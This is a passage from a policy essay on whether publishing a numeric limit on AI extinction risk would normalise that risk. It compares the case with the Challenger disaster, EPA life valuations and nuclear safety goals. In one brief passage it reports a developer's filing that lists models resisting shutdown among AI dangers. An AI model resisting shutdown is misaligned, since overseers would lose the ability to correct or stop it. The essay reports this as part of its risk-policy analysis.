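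Developers would also have an argument for relaxing the limit that would seem stronger every year. After a decade, they could point out that humanity was still here and argue that the limit had been too strict, just as the Air Force could point to its launches. But only survivors can examine that record, so it will never include an extinction, however high the risk has been. Even if AI carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten years.

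## Does silence normalise the risk just as much?

A developer that has never published a limit can also point to ten years without a disaster. Every release that harms nobody makes the next one look more ordinary, and since the developer never said how much risk was too much, it never has to defend the amount it takes. According to the silence reply, saying nothing normalises the risk at least as much as publishing a number would.

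The reply assumes that development already carries some risk, which leading developers admit. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It listed models that resist being shut down among the dangers, and said it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

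Anthropic did talk about the danger. But in the argument that silence normalises the risk just as much, "silence" means that nobody has stated a limit on the acceptable probability of extinction. A company can therefore talk about extinction regularly and still be silent in this sense.

### Ten releases at half a per cent

Suppose a developer releases ten models, and each has a separate 0.5% chance of causing human extinction. Nobody at the company has ever written that figure down. The chance that humanity survives all ten releases is

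0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951,

so the total risk is about 4.9%, or 400 million expected deaths. Nobody decided to accept a 4.9% risk. Each time, managers considered a single model that seemed about as safe as the one before.

They would also learn very little from ten safe releases. Suppose an employee starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that each release carries the 0.5% risk and a 50% chance that none does. After ten releases without a disaster, she should still put the chance that they are dangerous at 0.951 / (0.951 + 1), or about 49%. Most people would probably feel much safer than that after watching ten releases go well.

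A published limit of 0.5% per release would allow the same total risk. Publishing the limit would help only because outsiders could calculate the total for ten releases and ask whether anyone had meant to allow 4.9%. A limit of 0.5% for all ten releases together would allow only about 0.05% for each.

### The Space Shuttle before 1986

The best historical case for the silence reply is the American Space Shuttle. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how NASA had thought about the chance of losing a shuttle.

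Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The estimates for the main engines alone differed almost as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
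| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

These figures could be checked against the record of solid-fuel rockets. The official responsible for safety at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA replied that the count covered unmanned rockets and that, because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA explained that manned programmes relied on "engineering judgment" where unmanned ones used numerical probabilities. Feynman asked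 why, in that case, the managers' judgement was so far from the engineers'.

Without an agreed figure for the danger, NASA took earlier flights as proof of safety. O-rings had come back partly eroded by hot gas. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. That bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all, just as the O-rings weren't supposed to erode.

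The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last one all returned safely, but this was weak evidence about whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was correct, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The accident was much stronger evidence. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'.

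So an organisation can get used to a risk of about 1 in 100 without ever declaring it acceptable. But a published limit might not have saved the crew. The managers had an estimate of the risk but no limit on it. If NASA had promised to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 per flight, the managers would have announced that the shuttle was a hundred times safer than required. The limit would have grounded the shuttle only if somebody had compared it with the engineers' estimate.

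NASA also had written standards for its engines, and it loosened them. At first, an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice that time without failing. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. Then it was argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, not a crack. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman attributed the changes to the launch schedule, which engineers could not meet under the original rules. Critics expect a published limit to loosen in the same way.

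Feynman found one part of the shuttle where standards had not slipped. A separate group of programmers tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would. They treated any mistake found at that stage as very serious, and had found about six in all. The software's protection seems to have come from people whose job was to find fault with it, rather than from a stated probability. Even there, managers had begun to suggest cutting back the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

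### How a warning became routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how this happened. She concluded from the records that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, though many people believed they had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. Engineers first saw O-ring damage in 1981. They studied it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal because each step is small and nothing terrible follows.

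Her account complicates the reply that silence normalises the risk just as much. The people who normalised the O-ring damage signed documents before flight after flight saying that the risk was acceptable. They did not say how likely the joint was to fail, so the judgement reassured them without giving anyone a figure to check.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, criticised Vaughan in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* for replacing power with culture in her explanation. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe. In Perrow's view, the engineers had not come to see the danger as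 normal, and they lost the argument to people with more authority. Vaughan could reply that the same engineers had approved earlier flights with damaged seals, but by that evening some of them clearly thought the risk was too high.

A fixed limit might have helped if Vaughan is right, because engineers could have compared the damage with that limit instead of with the previous year's damage. But if Perrow is right, the limit would have helped only if somebody outside the chain of command could enforce it.

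Her theory also rests heavily on cases that ended badly. Engineers often accept small anomalies that turn out to be harmless, and those cases are rarely written about. But the theory does fit a second NASA disaster, the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Columbia broke up on its way home after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. NASA had by then calculated the chance of losing a shuttle several times, so having a risk estimate did not stop it from getting used to a warning.

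### What AI companies state now

AI companies' safety frameworks are more like NASA's paperwork than like silence. Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on how well they define the risk the company will tolerate. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. The companies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Google DeepMind says it sets no acceptance criteria for the risk from misaligned models, because its thresholds for that risk are exploratory.

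These scores measure documents rather than behaviour, and the researchers admit that the scoring involves judgement. Meta did best mainly because it lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent. The list is useful, but it doesn't say what probability of catastrophe would be acceptable. Companies scored almost nothing for consulting outsiders about how much risk to tolerate.

The assessment also records a company removing a number. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version only mentions "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The old figure described a capability and not a probability of harm, but outsiders could check it. Stelling and colleagues note that when a company doesn't explain such a change, nobody outside can tell whether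 it has learned something or weakened its promise.

Companies have written more about risk in 2026 without stating a numeric tolerance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that their frameworks still differ in how they define risk tiers and how much margin they leave before a threshold. In its May framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also promises to record what could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. A company that estimates a probability and then calls the risk acceptable must have some idea of how much risk would be too much, but OpenAI doesn't publish it.

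In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain large training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI said it is still building towards that standard. In November, its *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would be a capability threshold. A safety case needs a risk tolerance more directly, because developers can't argue that a system is safe enough without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

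Many companies set no acceptable probability of extinction and instead measure risk against a shifting baseline, a practice that Ziosi and colleagues criticise. The engineers Vaughan studied did much the same when they compared each damaged O-ring with the last.

### An agency that dropped a number

The United States ran something close to a test of silence in January 2026. For decades, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published a dollar value for the deaths and illnesses that cleaner air prevents. On 12 January, in its analysis of a new rule on gas turbines, it announced that it would no longer do so for ozone and fine particles, the tiny specks in soot that damage hearts and lungs. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency's reason: its old methods had often given the public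 "false precision and confidence". People who oppose a numeric limit on extinction risk make the same complaint.

Many people took the change as a sign of indifference. Joselow (2026) reported in the New York Times article *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* that the agency would count only the cost to industry. Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, protested that it would "still be considering lives saved", according to ABC News (2026). The agency said it would keep measuring emissions but leave out the dollar values until it trusted its models enough to calculate them.

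An invented example shows why critics weren't satisfied. A rule costs industry $150 million a year and prevents 20 early deaths. If the EPA values each of those lives at $10 million, the benefit is $200 million and the rule looks worthwhile. Without that value, the analysis shows a $150 million cost and a reduction in soot, measured in tons. The rule still prevents 20 deaths, but readers can't tell unless they know how many people a ton of soot kills. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* (2026) argued that the change hides the value of the lives from the public and makes it easier to weaken rules.

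Removing a number doesn't always look callous. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), when Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, it told the EPA to set pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. The firm suggests that Congress understood how much people dislike pricing lives. When the Reagan administration tried to price them, The Washington Post ran a headline in 1985 suggesting that a life might be worth "less than you thought". Another administration also got hostile headlines when it removed a number.

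Leaving out the value of a life looked principled in 1970 because the law also left out the cost to industry. In 2026 the value of a life was left out but the cost to industry was still counted. Developers are closer to the 2026 case, since they publish their revenue and test scores but not the probability of catastrophe they would accept.

The EPA decision has two serious weaknesses as evidence for the silence reply, though. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the turbine rule also loosened pollution limits, so some of the anger was surely about the pollution. The missing number was also a price that counted in favour of protecting people. A numeric tolerance is a limit on the risk, so removing it might look indifferent for a different reason, or not look indifferent at all.

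### Why a society might prefer not to say

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave the classic defence of leaving such things unsaid in *Tragic Choices* (1978). They wrote about goods that a society can't or won't provide to everyone who will die without them, such as kidney dialysis when machines were scarce. The society has to decide how many machines to pay for and who gets them. But its members believe that life is priceless, and an open decision to let some patients die contradicts that belief. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought this contradiction did harm beyond the deaths themselves, because people who watch their government put a price on a life may come to value life less and trust one another less.

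Societies therefore find ways to hide the choice. They may leave it to a jury that gives no reasons, or make it through a budget without mentioning patients. *Gordon Tullock on avoiding difficult decisions about saving lives* summarises a review in which the economist took a less forgiving view, that people hide these choices to spare themselves distress, even when the patients end up worse off.

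Dialysis gives mixed support to the case for silence. In the early 1960s, a committee of Seattle citizens chose which patients would get treatment. A 1962 magazine article appalled many readers by revealing that the committee had considered factors such as income and church attendance. Ten years later, Congress agreed to pay for the treatment of nearly everyone with kidney failure. Exposing the choice didn't make Americans care less about the patients, and it may have helped to save many of them. Calabresi and Bobbitt would add that Congress had restored the belief that life is priceless for kidney patients only, while people with other diseases still died for lack of money.

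The defence also depends on scarcity. With too few machines, somebody will die whatever the committee does, and hiding the choice spares everyone else from confronting it. No comparable shortage forces a developer to risk human extinction, so hiding the decision to do so mostly protects the developer.

The political theorist Jon Elster makes a subtler argument, which he calls the civilising force of hypocrisy, in his work on how assemblies write constitutions. A delegate speaking in public can hardly say "I support this because it will make me rich", so he appeals to the common good. He may not mean it, but he has to adjust his proposal until it roughly fits what he said, and he can't easily drop the principle when it stops suiting him.

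Applied to extinction, the argument favours a developer that declares "no risk to humanity is acceptable" while knowing that it is taking one. The declaration is hypocritical, but employees and critics can quote it whenever the company compromises on safety. They would lose that leverage if the company replaced it with an honest "one in a million".

However, this is a reason to profess a high standard in public, not to stay silent. A developer that has made no declaration has nothing to live up to. A phrase like "acceptable levels" does not set a standard either, because it commits the company neither to zero nor to any other figure. Hypocrisy also civilises people only if their audience can see the gap between their words and their conduct, and nobody outside an AI company can see how much risk it is running.

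Elster saw advantages in privacy too. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors, which let them change their minds without losing face. A regulator might likewise reach a better limit if its experts could argue in private first. That would support silence during the discussion, but not keeping the result secret.

### Is it really "just as much"?

A story that Calabresi told law students for over thirty years best illustrates the view that silence normalises a risk more than a number does. In the story, which appears in *A fable for our times*, a god offers society an invention that will let people see new places and spend more time with friends. In return, the god will kill 1,000 young men and women of his choosing. Almost all the students refuse the offer. Calabresi then asks them how the invention differs from the car.

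Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and nobody asked the public to approve a figure. The students rejected the god's bargain when its death toll was stated in advance, though they had grown up accepting a much higher toll from cars that nobody had stated. But a classroom story is weak evidence, and the students may have objected to a god who picks victims and kills them on purpose, which is very different from a road accident.

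The radon experiment, the closest thing to a controlled comparison, suggests that silence normalises a risk less than a published threshold does. A chart that included the official action level reassured homeowners with readings far below that level more than a test result alone did, though it alarmed those with readings above it.

That experiment measured reactions to a single reading, whereas silence is supposed to normalise a risk over years. Silence and a published number also seem to affect different people. At NASA, insiders grew used to the danger, while most of the public had never heard of it. Feynman complained that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were an airliner. The licence claim is about the public, and people who don't know about a risk haven't accepted it, so the shuttle is not evidence that silence earns a company as much public acceptance as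 a number would.

The two effects can also occur together, although "just as much" implies that they are alternatives. Publishing a number would not end the habituation that silence allows, because safe releases would keep accumulating under a published limit. The Air Force had a published limit on launch risk for years, and its record of safe launches still helped to justify raising it. Publishing could therefore make matters worse, even though silence is already bad, by adding official approval to a process that continues anyway. Whether it does depends on how much the number also restrains developers, and a limit that nobody enforces or checks against an honest estimate will restrain them very little.

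The reply is easier to defend if its supporters stop claiming that silence normalises the risk just as much as publication does. The shuttle shows that people can get used to a serious risk without a published tolerance. So a critic who wants to keep the number unpublished while development continues can't treat silence as the safe default, and needs to explain what will stop people in an AI company from getting used to the risk in the same way.

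### Refusing a number and stopping

Some critics can answer the silence reply because they want development to stop. They would publicly refuse to name any acceptable probability of extinction and halt the work that creates the risk. The silence reply doesn't apply to this position, because it is a criticism of people who run a risk without admitting it, and a society that had stopped would no longer be adding to the risk. Halt advocates such as Scher and colleagues also aren't silent, since they explain at length why they think the danger is too great.

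Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the expected danger. They never settled on an acceptable probability of disaster, but they had an intermediate option, which was to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a system more capable than the people containing it.

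A temporary halt postpones the question of how much risk to allow. Someone eventually has to decide that development is safe enough to restart, and that decision implies a tolerance for risk even if nobody writes it down. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a small example. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company gave no date for resuming its largest training run. When the run restarted, the public never learned what level of risk had been low enough. OpenAI now says it will advocate for international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop", which will raise the same question about when it may restart.

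Stopping can also do harm. Bostrom would count the deaths from diseases that a more advanced AI might have cured, and a country that halts alone may leave a less careful one to run the risk. A single developer is in an even weaker position. If it refuses to name a number and closes its laboratory, nobody can accuse it of normalising the risk, but its competitors will still be releasing models, and they won't have stated a limit either.

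## Can wording and design stop a limit from reading as approval?

Anyone who restarts development after a halt, or regulates it without halting it, may still publish a limit. They would want it to forbid high risks without seeming to approve of low ones. Two nuclear regulators faced this problem in the 1980s. The American regulator described the risk below its limit as "acceptable", while the British regulator called it "tolerable". The two also attached different duties to their numbers, and that difference mattered more than the wording.

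### The American safety goals

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American law required reactors to give the public "adequate protection" but didn't define it. Regulators had imagined severe accidents, made cautious assumptions about them and required equipment to cope with them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, they had never directly addressed how safe was safe enough, or quantified the risk they were implicitly accepting. After the accident, a presidential commission told the agency to explain its safety philosophy.

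In 1980, the agency's expert advisory committee sketched a set of limits, with an upper limit for each main risk that no plant could exceed and a lower goal to aim for. Operators would also keep making improvements that cost no more than $1 million per delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented. The committee gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as about 4,000 deaths.

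When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its preliminary ideas for safety goals in 1981, some members of the public made the same objections that critics now make about AI. According to the agency's summary, Marvin Lewis accused it of trying to provide "a number of lives which may be traded for profit". Norman Buske thought the goal diverted attention from a safety standard that people actually needed. Robert Alexander thought quantitative goals would fail because nobody could strictly verify them. After the agency issued a formal proposal in February 1982, another writer rejected any attempt to define acceptable risks, according to the archive entry for *Comments on NUREG-0880*.

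In its final policy of 1986, the agency replied that it was discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths". It said it would never regard a death from a reactor accident as routine or permissible. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer Lewis's complaint that power companies would earn the profit while people living nearby would bear much of the risk.

The policy's main limit protects people who live within a mile of a plant. Their risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. Accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit works out as

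0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005,

or 5 in 10 million per year. If 1,000 people live within a mile of the plant, that allows one expected death every 2,000 years. A second limit applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 Americans a year, which gives a limit of 2 in a million.

A limit stated as a percentage of ordinary danger sounds like a promise to add almost nothing, whereas one stated as a number of deaths sounds like the quota Lewis feared. But read literally, a percentage limit would let a riskier reactor pass if other accidents became more common.

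### What the agency took out

The agency revised its goals twice between the 1982 proposal and the final policy:

| | 1982 proposal | 1983 trial version | 1986 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of prompt death near a plant | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Same | Same |
| Area for the cancer limit | Within 50 miles | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Risk to society "as low as reasonably achievable" | Included | Removed | Not restored |
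| Value of avoiding radiation | $1,000 per person-rem | Same, mainly for plants that miss a goal | Removed |
| Chance of a large core melt | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | Removed |

Averaging the cancer risk over a smaller area made the limit stricter, because people far from a plant face less risk and lower the average. Most of the other changes removed something.

The most important thing the 1983 version dropped was the aim of making the risk as low as reasonably achievable. It also advised against further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives, which meant that a plant at the limit had done enough to reduce its risk. That is hard to distinguish from approving of the remaining risk, and using a different adjective for the risk would not have changed this.

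In 1986 the agency removed its figure of $1,000 per person-rem from the policy. A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. The nuclear industry's trade association had equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved, so by its conversion the agency's figure valued a life at about $10 million. Removing the figure made the policy look less like a trade of lives for money. The advisory committee had a separate fear, that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions.

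The policy also dropped the limit on core melts, although the committee wanted an objective of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or about one melt per century across a hundred reactors. It aimed instead for reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident "will not occur" at an American plant. This sounds stricter than one melt per century, but critics have no figure to check.

The agency said it wanted to avoid such accidents partly because they "can erode public confidence" in nuclear power. It also thought the 0.1% limits were low enough that people living or working near a plant would have "no special concern". So it expected the limits to reassure the public, as the licence claim predicts, though this doesn't show that anyone was reassured.

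Even after all this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still used the word "acceptable" in a draft revision it prepared in 2001, which was meant to define "an acceptable level of radiological risk".

### What the goals changed afterwards

Companies that met the goals still had to obey every existing regulation, and under the 1986 policy the goals could not replace those regulations or be the sole basis for a licence. The advisory committee wanted staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations were good enough, rather than to judge particular plants, and the commissioners supported this in 1987. The agency had compared a few of its past decisions with the trial goals and found that the goals would generally have led to the same decisions.

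The goals did influence how much more the agency demanded. In 2013, after the Fukushima accident, its staff considered requiring companies to move spent fuel out of crowded cooling pools sooner. They found that the risk from the pools was far below the safety goals and advised against the requirement. The staff may well have been right, but the case fits the licence claim, because once the risk met the published standard, people who wanted it lower had to explain why.

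Earlier in its history, the number also stayed the same while the event it covered became much worse, a change that anyone watching only the number between 1973 and 1976 would have missed. In 1973 regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident, meaning one in which somebody could receive more radiation than the rules for siting reactors allowed, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the advisory committee proposed the same one in a million for an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Both figures were only proposals, and experts had good reason to think that exceeding the siting doses was not necessarily a disaster. The 1986 policy suggested one in a million for a "large release" of radioactive material, and two years later the committee was still commenting on how to define one.

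### The British case for "tolerable"

In Britain the idea came from Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. In his 1986 report he asked the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk as a basis for debate by the public, experts and Parliament. It published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. According to the document, some experts had opposed public discussion of such risks because they believed most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk, and that talking about it would provoke objections to things that didn't really bother them. The regulator disagreed, and thought the final judgement belonged partly to the people who bear the risk.

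It also insisted that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". People who tolerate a risk live with it to gain some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and want it reduced further where possible. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". The regulator turned this into three bands, which for members of the public are:

| Band | Chance of death per year | What the operator must do |
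|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Make sure the risk stays there |

The upper limit roughly equals the yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident, and the lower boundary roughly equals that of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The upper limit for workers is more lenient, at 1 in 1,000. After a second public inquiry, at Hinkley Point, the regulator added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public near new nuclear stations.

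In the middle band, an operator must pay for a safety improvement unless its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by it, for a total of 0.05 expected deaths a year. A new valve would halve the risk for the plant's remaining 30 years, saving 0.75 expected lives. If a life is worth £2 million, the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cost more than £1.5 million. Under the British rule, the operator might have to buy it for £3 million or £5 million. The closer the risk is to the upper limit, the more the operator has to spend on reducing it.

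### Is the difference only verbal?

One could object that this only changes the vocabulary. A family living beside the plant has the same chance of dying whether the regulator calls the risk tolerable or acceptable. The writer who rejected any American policy on "acceptable risks" is unlikely to have been satisfied by a different word.

British ministers also found "tolerable" useful for getting reactors built. In July 1988 the Energy Secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told Parliament that the safety authorities considered the risk levels proposed for new stations tolerable for the planned reactor programme, as long as strict regulation continued (Hansard, 1988). Calling them "acceptable" would have given the programme much the same support.

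But the duty attached to the word is real. Operators are legally required to do better than the upper limit, not just to meet it. Figures for radiation at work suggest that the industry did. In 1992 the legal limit for a worker was still 50 millisieverts a year, while the average dose at nuclear power stations was about 1. The Health and Safety Executive reckoned the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 per millisievert, so a year at the legal limit carried a risk of

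50 × 0.00005 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400,

compared with 1 in 20,000 for the average worker. New official guidance aimed to keep workers' doses to 20 millisieverts a year or less, which brings the risk down to 1 in 1,000 at most.

The legal limit was fifty times these workers' average dose, which is good evidence that people don't have to treat a limit as an allowance. It doesn't prove that the duty to reduce exposure kept doses low, since a well-shielded reactor may expose most of its staff to little radiation anyway, and some workers received several times the average.

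The American regulator used the word "acceptable" and stopped looking for improvements once a plant met every goal, while the British regulator used "tolerable" and kept looking. Each word described its system fairly accurately, so a developer that used the British word but followed the American rule would mislead people. Britain has kept both the word and the duty to keep looking for improvements, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates nuclear safety, describes tolerability as central to its framework.

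### Five ways to design an extinction limit

Wording can therefore do little by itself, but a government could build several safeguards into a limit on extinction risk. They differ a lot in which of the three claims they help with:

| Design feature | Against the endorsement claim | Against the licence claim | Against the drift claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to keep reducing risk below the limit | Strong | Weak | Some help |
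| A limit set by a public body | Some help | Could backfire | Some help |
| Revision only downward | Weak | Weak | Strong, with loopholes |
| An expiry date | Some help | Some help | Depends on what happens at expiry |
| A statement that compliance is no permission | Some help | Weak | None |

**A duty to keep reducing risk** comes closest to defeating the endorsement claim, because developers would break the rule by leaving in place any risk they could cheaply avoid, even one below the limit. The duty doesn't do much against the licence claim, because a company that can say it met the limit and then did everything practicable to reduce the risk has an even better defence than one that merely met the limit.

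Copying the British bands would also ruin the idea. If the chance of extinction is one in a million per year, each person's risk is at the edge of the "broadly acceptable" band, where the regulator stops asking for improvements. The bands in the table measure the risk to one person, so a hazard to one village can fall in the same band as a hazard to every village on Earth. The American limit for people near a plant has the same defect. An extinction risk of 5 in 10 million per year would satisfy it, even though that means 4,100 expected deaths a year.

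A duty based on total deaths would be far more demanding. Halving a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction would save those same 4,100 expected lives a year. At $10 million per life, that is worth $41 billion a year, and a rule of gross disproportion could oblige a developer to spend considerably more. But it is hard to know which measure would halve the risk. British nuclear inspectors can ask whether an operator follows the best industrial practice, because engineers have learned what works from decades of running reactors. For superintelligence, the best practice is whatever the most careful company is doing, which may not be nearly enough.

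**A limit set by a public body** avoids the most offensive form of endorsement, in which a company decides how much risk it may impose on strangers for its own profit. Lewis would still object, since he was writing to a public body. The British regulator earned some trust through its independence and its powers. It could refuse permission to build or restart a plant, and its site inspectors aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time on site. No AI company currently faces a similar regulator for extinction risk.

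But public authority can strengthen social licence. Parkinson could cite the safety authorities' judgement in Parliament because it didn't come from a reactor company. An AI developer that kept within an official limit could cite the government's judgement in the same way.

It is also unclear which public should decide. Nearly everyone within a mile of an American reactor can vote in American elections, but if Congress set a limit on extinction risk, about 96% of the expected deaths it allowed would be in other countries. An international body would represent more of the people at risk, but would probably take much longer to agree on a number.

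**Revision only downward** would prevent the published figure from drifting upward, but officials could still loosen the limit by rounding, changing how companies estimate their risk or redefining the event. The proposals of the 1970s show how much a new definition could loosen it. If "extinction" came to mean the death of literally everyone within a year, a catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors would no longer count. A one-way rule would therefore have to cover the definition and the method of calculation as well as the number. A legislature could still repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly.

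The rule might also lead officials to start with a lenient limit, or to put off tightening it until they are certain, because they know they could never loosen a figure that proved too strict.

Britain sets tougher benchmarks for new reactors than for old ones, so it can raise standards without closing every existing plant. This approach might work better for AI than for reactors. A nuclear station runs for decades, so stricter rules for new designs take a long time to affect the whole industry, whereas developers replace their leading AI models within months.

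**An expiry date** on the limit would force developers and regulators to justify it again. British nuclear operators already face something similar. To run a plant beyond an agreed period, they must review it against modern standards and convince the regulator that it should continue. Each reactor also shuts down periodically for inspection and can't restart without consent. Such pauses work against the habit NASA developed of treating every safe flight as a reason to approve the next.

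An expiry date's effect on drift depends on what happens if nobody agrees on a new limit. If development then has to stop, developers have a reason to negotiate and accept a stricter figure, but if the limit simply lapses, they gain by stalling. Either way, they can ask for a higher number at each renewal. The expiry date would also have to apply to training and release rather than to copies already in use, because a regulator can keep a reactor shut but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

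**A statement that compliance is not permission** blocks the usual inference that a rule allows whatever it doesn't forbid. It is the easiest of the five features to add but probably the weakest. Readers often miss qualifications, as the headlines about 50 deaths in Anthropic's draft bill showed, and a developer quoting the limit has an incentive to leave the statement out.

The disclaimer in the American policy was true because other rules decided whether a plant could run. An AI law with the same disclaimer but no separate licensing requirement would leave developers free to do anything below the limit. Critics could then reasonably ignore the disclaimer and judge the law by what it let companies do.

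### Why a reactor limit is easier to defend

Even a well-designed extinction limit would lack some of what makes a reactor limit reasonable, because nuclear regulators could compare reactors with an alternative. The second American goal was that nuclear power should be about as safe as other practical ways of generating electricity, or safer. The advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large plant generates in a year. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. Anyone who rejected nuclear power on those figures would have had to explain why coal was better.

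A developer of superintelligence can make a similar argument only if going without superintelligence would also put humanity at risk. Bostrom would point to the people who will die of diseases that it might cure. But that weighs individual deaths against human extinction, and less powerful AI might find many of the same cures. If there is a safer way to get most of the benefit, a limit set by comparing the alternatives would be very close to zero.

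Reactor risks are also easier to estimate than AI risks, because engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, then work out which combinations of failures would release radiation. Even so, the British regulator warned against taking a figure such as one in a million literally. It first calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release at about one in a million a year. After allowing for factors it couldn't quantify, such as human error, it put the true figure between one in a million and one in 100,000. With AI, almost all the factors that matter are ones nobody can quantify.

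According to the same document, the regulator in 1992 would not credit a reactor's computer system with a failure rate lower than about 1 in 10,000 each time it had to act, because programs could contain hidden design faults and nobody could test every combination of inputs. The regulator wanted simple programs, separate from those that ran the plant, with a conventionally wired system as a backup. A frontier model is far more complicated than a program that shuts down a reactor, and there may be no simpler device that could reliably stop it.

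Reactor operators also plan for failure. They build containment around the core, prefer sites with few people nearby and rehearse evacuations, so a meltdown need not kill anyone. Evacuation would not work against a threat to all of humanity, because there would be nowhere safe to send people.

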